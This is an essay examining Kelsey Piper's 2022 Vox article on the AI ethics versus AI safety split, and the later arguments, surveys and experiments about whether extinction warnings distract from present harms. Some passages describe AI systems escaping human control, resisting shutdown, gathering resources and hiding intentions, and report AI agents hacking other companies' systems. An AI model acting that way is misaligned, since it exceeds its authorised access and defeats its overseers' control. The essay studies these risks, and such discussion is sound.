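# Kelsey Piper's 2022 Vox article on the split between AI ethics and AI safety

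## What Piper's article argued

Kelsey Piper's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022) is a short article about a quarrel between two groups concerned about artificial intelligence (AI). One group, whose field is usually called AI ethics, works on the harms AI does now, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. The other, whose field is called AI safety, works on preventing catastrophes from more advanced systems, including the loss of human control over them. Piper thinks the world needs both and that the hostility between them is avoidable. The American news site Vox published the article on 10 August 2022, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

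Piper was then a staff writer at Future Perfect, a section of Vox with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and supplies AI safety with much of its money and many of its people. According to the entry *Kelsey Piper* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, she founded Stanford University's effective altruism group as a student and joined Vox in September 2018, a month before Future Perfect launched. About a year later, in a talk at an effective altruism conference titled *Future Perfect*, she described the section as journalism "from an effective-altruist lens" and called herself an effective altruist. But she also said that Future Perfect was not a project of the movement, and that it would report in detail if one of the movement's favourite charity evaluators turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts. Her background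 was therefore much closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, though her article passes on complaints about both.

### The two camps and what joins them

Piper defines AI ethics as work on the moral concerns that AI systems raise, and says that most of it deals with data privacy and AI bias. Bias here means unfair results for some groups of people, which often come from a system's training data. Her example is a system that refuses women the credit limits it would grant a man with identical qualifications. She links to a November 2019 Washington Post report about the Apple Card, whose issuer, Goldman Sachs, was accused of doing this. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no breach of fair-lending law, so what Piper presented as a plain instance of bias was a disputed allegation. Another of her links leads to a stronger example, an experimental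 recruiting tool at Amazon that favoured men over women.

She calls the second camp AI alignment, after the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Alignment is the core of the wider field of AI safety, and Piper switches freely between the two names. The danger she describes is that people's methods of training and overseeing AI will work less and less well as the systems grow more powerful, until humanity has handed its future to systems whose goals "we don't understand and can no longer influence". She says both camps have teams at universities and AI companies, but fewer companies have an alignment team.

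Piper argues that AI ethics and AI safety are closely related, starting from the fact that nobody fully understands AI systems. Research into the internal workings of AI models is one approach to alignment, and she says it is also crucial for finding out when and where a model misleads people or discriminates against them. Ethicists and alignment researchers may therefore want the same research.

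Piper goes further and calls alignment, "in some ways", the problem of bias "writ (terrifyingly) large". In both cases, society gives more and more decisions to systems that it does not fully understand and cannot always audit, and that lawmakers know too little about to regulate well. The comparison is persuasive about the circumstances of the two problems but less so about the faults themselves. A biased lending model has typically learned its data too faithfully. In the case alignment researchers fear most, a misaligned system pursues an aim that nobody meant to give it, and the damage it could do has no obvious limit. A remedy for the first fault might do nothing for the second. The comparison does support a shared interest in audits, oversight and competent regulators, which is probably all Piper needs from it.

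Piper next describes the AI systems of 2022 as "in a sense, 'stupid'", because they were narrow in scope and short of computing power. They mostly did harm by repeating the harms in their training data or by serving people who deliberately misused them. She writes that the danger was limited because the systems lacked a good model of the world and had little connection to "the levers of power". She did not expect either limit to last, since some teams were training models to understand the world better and others were trying hard to build AI-powered drones, bombs, factories and precision manufacturing tools. Making systems steadily smarter without understanding their goals or having a good way to monitor them "sets us up for disaster", she argues, perhaps as soon as "a few decades from now". She therefore sees a need for both ethics research on current AI and alignment research on future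 systems.

This argument has a gap that matters for the rest of the article. Even if AI systems become more capable and powerful, expecting disaster also requires believing that they will have something like goals, that those goals may differ from what people want, and that people will not notice or correct this in time. Piper links to an introduction to the alignment problem but does not argue for these claims. That is reasonable for a newsletter column, but many on the ethics side doubt this step, and a reader could finish the article without learning that they do.

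### The complaints and the evidence for them

Piper writes that the two groups do not get along. People in AI ethics, she says, think that alignment researchers ignore real problems to obsess over future ones that may never arrive, and often do not even know what the ethicists are working on. She says many alignment researchers regard much of the ethics work at top AI companies as glorified public relations, which lets the companies profess concern and avoid embarrassment without changing where AI development is heading.

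Piper supports the first complaint by quoting Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director at OpenAI. Clark had written that some people who work on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms of AI. Piper quotes only the second half of his sentence. *Spicy takes about AI policy* gives the full version, in which Clark was explaining why it is so hard to bring the AI world "together around one table", and he finished by calling the habit very alienating. The omitted half would have helped Piper's case, because Clark blames the rift there on how one side behaves. His remark is also an admission, since he works at a safety-minded company, and nobody from AI ethics makes the ethics camp's central complaint in the article.

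Piper relies heavily on Clark, linking to five of his posts to support points ranging from the public-relations charge to the attitudes of company leaders. The posts come from a thread that Clark (2022) began on Saturday 6 August, four days before the article appeared. He offered one "spicy take" on AI policy for every like he received, a format that rewards provocation. In an early post, Clark claimed that a surprisingly large fraction of AI policy work at big technology companies consists of getting governments to look away from some area of technical progress. This resembles the public-relations charge, but it concerns policy staff rather than the people who study bias. The posts are useful as insider opinion, but they are weak evidence for a claim about what two whole research communities think of each other.

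Piper complicates the charge in two ways. She says many alignment researchers make it against others in their own camp, accusing them of making AI more powerful and more dangerous in the name of learning how to make it safe. On the most pessimistic view, almost all ethics, safety and alignment work is just building stronger AI "with better PR". She also says many ethics researchers would love to do more, but their employers do not treat the work as a technical priority. She quotes Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, who joked in July 2020 that she had an AI ethics joke but could not tell it until PR, legal and "our partners in the Department of Defense" had approved it. The joke reflects worse on the companies than on the ethicists. Critics within AI ethics had complained for years about "ethics washing", the use of ethics programmes as decoration, so the camps agreed on this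 point more than Piper's presentation suggests.

The article's only numerical evidence is a statement that in "surveys of AI ethics experts" most do not expect top companies to change their development practices to put moral and societal concerns first. It links to a single survey, *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021), which Pew Research Center ran with Elon University around July 2020. Pew asked whether, by 2030, most AI systems used by "organizations of all sorts" would employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good. Of 602 respondents, 68% said no and 32% said yes.

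The Pew Research Center survey differs somewhat from Piper's description of it. It asked about the state of most AI systems in 2030 across organisations in general, including governments, rather than whether top companies would change their practices. Most respondents were not specialists in AI ethics. Pew emailed invitations to more than 10,000 people, starting with a list of experts from its earlier studies of the internet's future, some of whom it had first identified through their predictions about the internet in the early 1990s. It then added people with a known interest in AI ethics, digital health and other topics, and anyone invited could pass the link on. Among respondents who described their main area of interest, 37% were professors or teachers, 14% research scientists and 13% futurists or consultants. About three-quarters of those who gave a location lived in North America. Pew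 calls the survey nonscientific and warns against projecting the results onto any other population.

The written answers are closer to Piper's reading than the answers to the headline question are. Respondents repeatedly worried that powerful companies and governments control AI and have motives other than ethics, chiefly profit and social control. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that many well-informed people were pessimistic about ethical AI in 2020. It cannot show what most AI ethics experts thought, and it has no bearing on whether corporate ethics teams were doing public relations, which is the point Piper connects it to.

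### Climate researchers and scarce attention

Piper argues that the quarrel is unnecessary by comparing AI with climate science. She writes that researchers who study the present effects of warming do not tend to bitterly condemn those who study its long-term effects, and that people who project worst-case scenarios do not tend to call work on today's heat waves a waste of time. She says one could easily imagine an AI field like that, "much healthier for it". The comparison is important to her article because it makes the hostility seem like something that needs explaining rather than something natural.

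Piper argues that the infighting has to do with how little the public understands about AI. When attention and resources feel scarce, people feel threatened by projects they consider wrongheaded, because those projects win engagement at the expense of their own. She had expressed a similar worry about publicity in her earlier talk to effective altruists. News coverage, she said, might teach the public a simple story in which careless technology companies need regulating, when the truth might be that anyone building advanced AI, regulated or not, would run into very hard technical problems. Popularising the wrong story could use up public approval needed later for the right one.

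Piper describes a second kind of scarcity, inside the companies. She writes that leaders of the big labs disagree about how much safety matters, and that those who dismiss it have different motives. Some sincerely believe AI will be so good for the world that they have a duty to move fast. Others do not expect it to transform anything in their lifetimes. A more cynical group knows how powerful AI may become but wants no oversight, because its members think they are better than any institution that might hold them accountable. Ethics staff, meanwhile, are often isolated and have to fight to get their own colleagues to take them seriously. Piper concludes that people can work on different problems in a healthy field, but not in one that is struggling to define itself and fears it will achieve nothing.

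She introduces all this as "my instinct", and it should be read that way, since she interviews nobody about their motives and cites no study of the two communities. But her claim grows stronger by the end of the piece, from something "related to" the infighting to gaps that, "in my view, drive most of the divides". The stronger version can at least be tested, because if scarce attention drives the hostility, the hostility ought to ease once the public starts paying attention to AI.

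### What the article leaves out

The most surprising absence is Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to either withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for complying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru has always said that Google fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out the following month.

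Anyone in AI ethics in 2022 knew this story, and it fits awkwardly with both halves of Piper's account. It is hard to call ethics work glorified public relations when a company parts with a leading ethicist over a paper criticising the technology it is building. The episode also suggests that the ethicists' trouble with the AI companies went well beyond colleagues not taking them seriously. In 2019 Piper had covered the collapse of Google's outside ethics council, whose unpaid volunteers were to meet four times a year and whose advice Google's researchers could ignore. The council would have been much better evidence for the public-relations complaint than a survey about 2030.

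Piper also never says who funds either camp, which is odd because her explanation rests partly on scarce resources. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) identified wealthy technologists such as Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as backers of AI safety. Ethics researchers drew on company salaries, university posts and older philanthropies. The institute Gebru founded after Google, for instance, started with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. If one camp distrusts the other's rich patrons, some of the resentment may be about where the money comes from, and more public attention would not fix that.

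Future Perfect launched with a $380,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, Nieman Lab reported in 2018. The EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists the BEMC Foundation as a major donor from 2021 to 2023, when Piper wrote the article. Vox disclosed in *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) that BEMC's major funder was also an early investor in Anthropic, and that the foundation has no editorial input. There is no sign that the money influenced Piper, but her main source was a co-founder of Anthropic, and the 2022 article included neither that disclosure nor any mention of her own ties to effective altruism.

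## What each camp holds against the other

In Piper's article, a co-founder of Anthropic gives the ethicists' main complaint, which is that alignment researchers neglect real problems for imaginary ones. Gebru, an ethicist, makes a more serious charge in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, an essay WIRED published on 30 November 2022. She argues that the AI safety movement helps to cause the harms that ethicists study.

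### The ethicists' case

Gebru writes that "research priorities follow the funding" and that marginalised groups are harmed as a result. In her account, effective altruists decided that the world's most pressing problem was to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities or better, from exterminating humanity. They thought AGI was probably inevitable, so they set out to make it beneficial, with billionaires' money. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Five years later OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, and its rivals raced to build larger ones, which produced hateful text and disinformation in bulk. Anthropic then raised $704 million, mostly from billionaires whom Gebru links to effective altruism. Her counterexample is Te Hiku Media, which built language technology for te reo Māori under a licence designed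 to benefit Māori first.

The essay makes a stronger case about who paid than about what the payments caused. Two of its examples of recklessness come from companies that did not grow out of effective altruism. Meta withdrew the public demo of its Galactica model after three days because researchers had prompted it to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Stability AI dismissed OpenAI's limits on image generation as "paternalistic", and OpenAI then dropped some of them. Gebru could answer that OpenAI started the race these companies joined.

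The safety side concedes part of this. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, grants in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic give "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. He also admits that safety researchers long treated talk of slowing AI down as nearly taboo, for fear of looking like Luddites. He replies that the taboo has broken and many of them now want to slow down. That answers Gebru about what the movement wants today, but it doesn't rebut most of her account of what its money built.

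The ethicists also argue that the harms they study are documented. In 2018 Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, and held him for about 30 hours after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. People in his position have little say over which software the police buy.

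*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a catalogue of the two camps' grievances, quotes Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote the stochastic parrots paper with Gebru, as saying that elites are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". On this view, people in the safety camp worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm that could reach them. Safety researchers seldom dispute the documented harms. They usually reply that AI could also do something worse, and that a person's privilege has no bearing on whether their worry is correct.

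Ethicists answer that the worse danger safety researchers warn of is speculation. Meredith Whittaker, whose joke Piper had quoted, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Bristow and colleagues report more specific objections, that safety researchers do not explain how AI would kill everyone, assign probabilities without evidence and rely on a faulty analogy with nuclear weapons. Gebru rejects the burden of proof. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that when reporters ask how she knows there are no "magical machine gods", she replies that she is the wrong person to ask.

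Häggström accepts the burden of proof and sets out the steps that Piper skipped. He argues that people can probably build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, since evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search that is unlikely to have found the best design. They may do so fairly soon. Unless developers take great care, such a machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare. He supports the last step with two ideas from the safety literature. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off, gather resources and hide its intentions from people who might interfere.

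Häggström admits that he has not proved the last step. The orthogonality thesis shows that dangerous goals are possible, but not how often training will produce them, and the ethicists can fairly ask for evidence on that point. Some evidence has appeared since 2022. By September 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked into other companies' systems. These incidents are far less serious than extinction, and they fit Gebru's description of current AI as faulty and unreliable fairly well. But a system that breaks into a network nobody meant it to attack is both a defective product and a small loss of human control, so the two camps can no longer classify every incident as either a present harm or an imaginary one.

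### Warnings that suit the companies

By 2026 Gebru was putting more weight on a different charge. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, an interview broadcast by the American news programme Democracy Now! on 1 October 2026, she said that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests.

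She had a recent example. Two days earlier, President Trump and technology executives including Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. A transcript of the same interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), opens with the signing. The charge had also spread well beyond AI ethics. Stoller (2026) made it as a campaigner against monopolies in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*.

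Talk of extinction could benefit AI companies in several ways. Bristow and colleagues note that it makes a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It lets executives present themselves as the only people who understand the danger. It can lead to costly rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. A company can also call for regulation of future machines while escaping rules on the products it sells now, along with awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. Critics also argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms.

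*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the fullest reply. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the safety camp, begins with people who have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Other people risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander also lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as unaffiliated with any big company. This is a mistake, since Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn about AI, but his resignation still supports Alexander's point.

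He then shows that Amodei held these views before he had a company to promote. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped AI developers could be brought to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to head off an arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's Greg Brockman kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

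This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger as a sales pitch. It is much weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, which does not require anyone to be lying. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that he helped write and that leave his company in business. In Alexander's own anecdote, one man worried about catastrophe and another worried about winning worked at the same firm, which went on to be very successful.

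Some people on each side accept that the warnings are sincere. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, told Democracy Now! that there is "a bunch of reason to be cynical" about the chief executives but that they mean what they say. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees that the alarm "isn't just marketing hype" but sees no reason to share it. He thinks AI safety people believe in the danger because nearly all of them belong to the Rationalists, a subculture that is devoted to clear reasoning and has worried about AI for two decades.

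Gebru's account of the motive has become hard to test because it explains both selling shares and not selling them. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were "amping up this rhetoric" before selling shares to the public, then said they were using it as an excuse not to sell them. The capture charge is easier to check, because it depends on what rules the companies support. The voluntary standards count in Gebru's favour. Altman and Amodei's request to the UN Security Council for international standards a week earlier counts against her, though that depends on whether those standards would be binding.

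### The safety researchers' case

Safety researchers argue mainly from scale, since extinction would kill everyone, including the people affected by every other problem. In a 2023 remark that Häggström quotes from Rolling Stone, Hinton said that digital intelligence might replace humans as the "apex intelligence", and that this threatened humanity more than bias and discrimination did, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres left out those last 14 words when they quoted Hinton in a 2024 paper. The omission makes Hinton seem to dismiss bias and discrimination, when he was ranking them as the lesser threat.

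The argument used to rely on longtermism, the view that the huge number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in our decisions today. Häggström still finds that reasoning valid but no longer likes to use it in public. He says that if AI could kill everyone alive within years, appealing to people thousands of years from now is needlessly roundabout and may make the problem sound less urgent.

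Ethicists have replied by questioning what counts as existential. Bristow and colleagues point out that they use the word more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Gebru says she asked Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human, whereas AI could, and he thought that settled the matter. Gebru thought his answer showed which dangers billionaires can imagine for themselves. The scale argument also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance of extinction from AI is as close to nil as many ethicists believe, the size of the harm adds little, and people who multiply an enormous harm by a guessed probability can justify almost anything.

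The second charge, which Piper reported, is that ethics work at big companies is often public relations. The strongest version of this charge is about the ethics staff's power within the firm more than their sincerity. An ethics team can publish principles and make a chatbot more polite, but if it cannot stop a launch, its main effect may be to reassure the public. Microsoft gave critics an example in March 2023, when it laid off its ethics and society team while rushing AI into its products, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

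Ethicists largely agree with the criticism of the companies but object to the conclusion drawn about ethicists themselves, and their best evidence is Google's break with Gebru. They can also make the same charge against the safety camp, because a safety team that cannot stop a launch reassures the public in the same way, and a company that warns of extinction while selling the product gets good publicity for appearing concerned.

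A less prominent complaint is that a demand for justice, such as an instruction to make lending fair, does not tell engineers what to build. Safety researchers tend to look for technical solutions to abstractly stated problems. The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose a lender sorts applicants from two groups into high risk, of whom 80% would default, and low risk, of whom 20% would, with the same rates in each group. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B would default overall, the lender must label half of group A high risk but only a sixth of group B. Among people who would have repaid, it wrongly flags 20% in group A and about 5% in group B. Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved in 2016 that no scoring system can avoid this kind of conflict unless the groups have equal overall rates or the predictions are perfect, so someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

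The best reply is that alignment has the same problem, only less obviously. Bristow and colleagues observe that "alignment" sounds like bringing two well-defined things into line, but nobody has settled whether an AI system should follow people's stated wishes, their behaviour or their interests. There is also no agreed way to combine the wishes of people who disagree. Bristow and colleagues add that disadvantaged people often learn to want less than would be good for them, so a system that satisfies their preferences may preserve the disadvantage. Ethicists can also reply that the requirement need not be an engineering one. Many of them, for example, want a ban on face recognition in policing.

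Häggström concluded that calls for the other side to back away "come overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", though he had expected to find each camp accusing the other of stealing the limelight. Apart from an occasional snide remark, he found few safety researchers who wanted ethicists to lower their profile. The safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about the ethicists' work, but they are annoyed by the insistence that talk of catastrophe is harmful and should stop.

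He bases this finding on his reading of the literature and his conversations, without counting anything. He also openly says he is mostly on the safety side himself, and people may be more polite about ethics in front of someone who has taught it. Still, the finding is plausible because the distraction argument is inherently a request that the other side talk less, and a 2023 editorial in Nature has that request in its title.

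It is less clear what the asymmetry shows about the camps, because a group that is winning attention has no need to ask its rivals for silence and can still treat them badly. Among the ethicists' grievances, Bristow and colleagues list safety researchers who dismissed bias as a "pet issue" and others who gloated over their own press coverage. Jack Clark described the same habit when he remarked on people who ignore or minimise present harms.

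### Doubts about the two camps

In a July 2023 post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, Bender argued that calling the quarrel a "schism" wrongly implies that a single field split in two. The history supports her. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace alignment to mid-twentieth-century worries about controlling machines and, more recently, to a close-knit community concerned with existential risk. The two fields have often had little contact. Bender's point also counts against Piper, who describes two factions "working to prevent AI dangers" and so assumes a shared project that Bender does not recognise. But fields with separate origins can still need the same audits and laws, so the history does not show that cooperating would be a mistake.

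Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is a caricature of real differences. They say the labels are misleading because longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and because calling only extinction a matter of "safety" implies that wrongful arrests are not. Both camps think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, want regulation, and fear that flaws built in today will be hard to remove later. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

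The paper is a little too optimistic about how much of this conflict can be resolved. The first real difference it lists is how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers expect this to become possible, while ethicists consider the likelihood negligible for the foreseeable future. According to the paper, this disagreement feeds the others, including whether each side believes the other is acting in good faith. The paper omits some references, and the names of everyone who commented on drafts, because the topic was so sensitive. These omissions make some of the grievances hard to check, and they suggest that people in both camps felt the division was real.

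Others count three camps instead of two. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), divide the field into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, who want AI for commercial or national advantage. Häggström's third group is the accelerationists, who fear that caution will delay AI's benefits. He sees the ethics and safety camps as natural allies against them. Yet in a public debate in June 2023, the ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued alongside the accelerationist Yann LeCun that AI poses no existential threat.

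Torres groups AI safety with acceleration and traces both to TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements from transhumanism to longtermism. Torres expects safety researchers to join the race to build advanced AI once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström calls Torres's argument "grievance archaeology". Bristow and colleagues reply more mildly that a field can outgrow objectionable origins, and that the critics themselves are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs.

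Deogin (2023) makes a third proposal, which is meant to work whether or not the camps agree about risk. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the EA Forum, attributes both kinds of harm to the power of a few AI companies to make decisions for everyone without oversight. If AI is stupid, these companies impose biased and unreliable systems on people who never agreed to them, and if it is close to superintelligence, they gamble with everyone's lives. Even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if someone connected it to nuclear weapons. Deogin therefore wants both camps to campaign together to restrict AI research and put the companies under public control.

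The proposal is attractive because people can support it without changing their minds about extinction. But their disagreement about that risk matters again when they choose a remedy. If AI doesn't threaten anyone's survival, the harm it does is a reason to regulate it, as with most industries, but perhaps not to halt the research. Breaking up the biggest companies would spread power more widely, but it could also cause the faster race that safety researchers fear. Licensing a few trusted labs might slow the race but would concentrate power further. Deogin's restriction on research avoids that dilemma, and it may not be too far from Gebru's own views, since her 2022 essay complained that companies were stripping out safety features "instead of slowing down". But she would have to campaign for it alongside the movement she blames for starting the race.

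## Whether the quarrel is over attention or over the risk itself

Piper attributed the hostility to a feeling that attention and resources are scarce. People can fear a loss that never happens, so it helps to ask whether attention to AI safety really takes anything away from AI ethics before asking whether that fear is what divides the camps.

### Fixed and growing attention

Häggström describes two ways that concern about AI safety could affect AI ethics. If there is a fixed pool of attention and money for the social consequences of AI, AI ethics must lose whatever AI safety gains. But a warning about extinction might also convince people that AI matters in general, in which case the pool would grow and some of the new attention would go to ethics.

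Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 70 about present harms and 30 about catastrophe. A famous scientist then warns of extinction, and the articles about catastrophe double to 60. If newspapers still have room for only 100, articles about present harms fall to 40. If instead the warning interests editors so much that they publish 200 articles, 110 of them about catastrophe, the other 90 are about present harms, 20 more than before. AI ethics gets more coverage whenever the total grows by more than the coverage of AI safety does.

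In the invented example of a growing pool, ethics gets more articles but its share falls from 70% to 45%. That should please an ethicist who counts articles, but one who looks at what leads the news may feel pushed aside. Critics of AI safety often complain about who dominates the conversation, while the available studies mostly measure how much concern or support ethics has in absolute terms, so the critics and the studies could both be right.

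### Experiments on the public

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in 2024. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

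In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the experiments but tested the distraction argument with three ratings. "Capability" measured whether AI would cause a harm or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" measured the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" measured how significant it would be if it did. Study 1 used only the capability question. They then realised it might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study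 2 and used all three ratings in Study 3.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in Study 1 and by a smaller amount in Study 3 that could easily have been chance. The perceived likelihood of immediate harms did not reliably change.

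The exception was in Study 2, where the headlines about catastrophe lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is not a good reason to ignore the result, but the effect did not replicate. In Study 3 the same rating rose by 0.11 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.67. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, so any real effect is probably small.

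Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In Study 3, every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms include human extinction.

The experiments compare people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing. In a real newspaper, five stories about extinction may replace five about wrongful arrests, and readers may see such stories for months. More importantly, ethicists are more afraid of losing money and lawmakers' time than of losing public concern. Joy Buolamwini, who tested the face-analysis programs with Gebru, argued in October 2023 that talk of hypothetical catastrophe shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". A survey of the public wouldn't detect such a shift if people went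 on worrying about biased lending while a foundation moved its grants elsewhere, a legislature spent its session on catastrophic risk or an AI company replaced its fairness researchers with alignment researchers.

### Laws, money and searches in 2023

In spring 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, Hinton resigned from Google, and leading researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction. That December, Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher who places himself closer to the safety camp, used five kinds of evidence to examine whether AI ethics had suffered as a result.

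Grunewald began with policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and other present harms. But three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out, though he thought it natural for an international meeting to focus on global dangers. The executive order was his better example, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so it is weak evidence of how AI ethics has fared since.

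Funding for work on current harms grew, which supports the same conclusion as the order. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Grants to Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Grunewald acknowledged that grants can take months to arrange and that a change of mood may take longer to reach funders.

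Grunewald also used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms. For ten of them he could not distinguish the effect from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varied), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender by 0.4, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3. He named copyright as the one possible exception to his reassuring conclusion, but he also estimated a small negative effect on searches for "AI ethics" (−0.1, with a 95% interval of −0.24 to −0.02). His method allowed for general interest in AI but assumed that no other hidden cause affected both sets of searches. He said this assumption was not accurate and called the evidence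 weak.

Ethics advocates also gained followers on Twitter faster during and after that spring, with visible jumps for Bender and Whittaker. Both were prominent critics of the extinction warnings, so people may have followed them more for their part in the quarrel than for their work on present harms.

Grunewald's last piece of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism, which is more relevant to Piper's argument about climate research. His evidence as a whole makes it unlikely that AI ethics suffered badly in 2023. But it cannot show how much attention or money ethicists would have received if nobody had warned of extinction, because ChatGPT was raising interest in almost everything related to AI at the time.

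In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument from newspapers and blogs. According to the argument, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether the pattern existed, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

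They judged the argument "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success explained this more simply than fear of extinction did. Executives already had the power to dominate policy debates. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They conceded that there could be some trade-off, since cleaning bias and abuse out of training data, for instance, might do nothing about existential risk.

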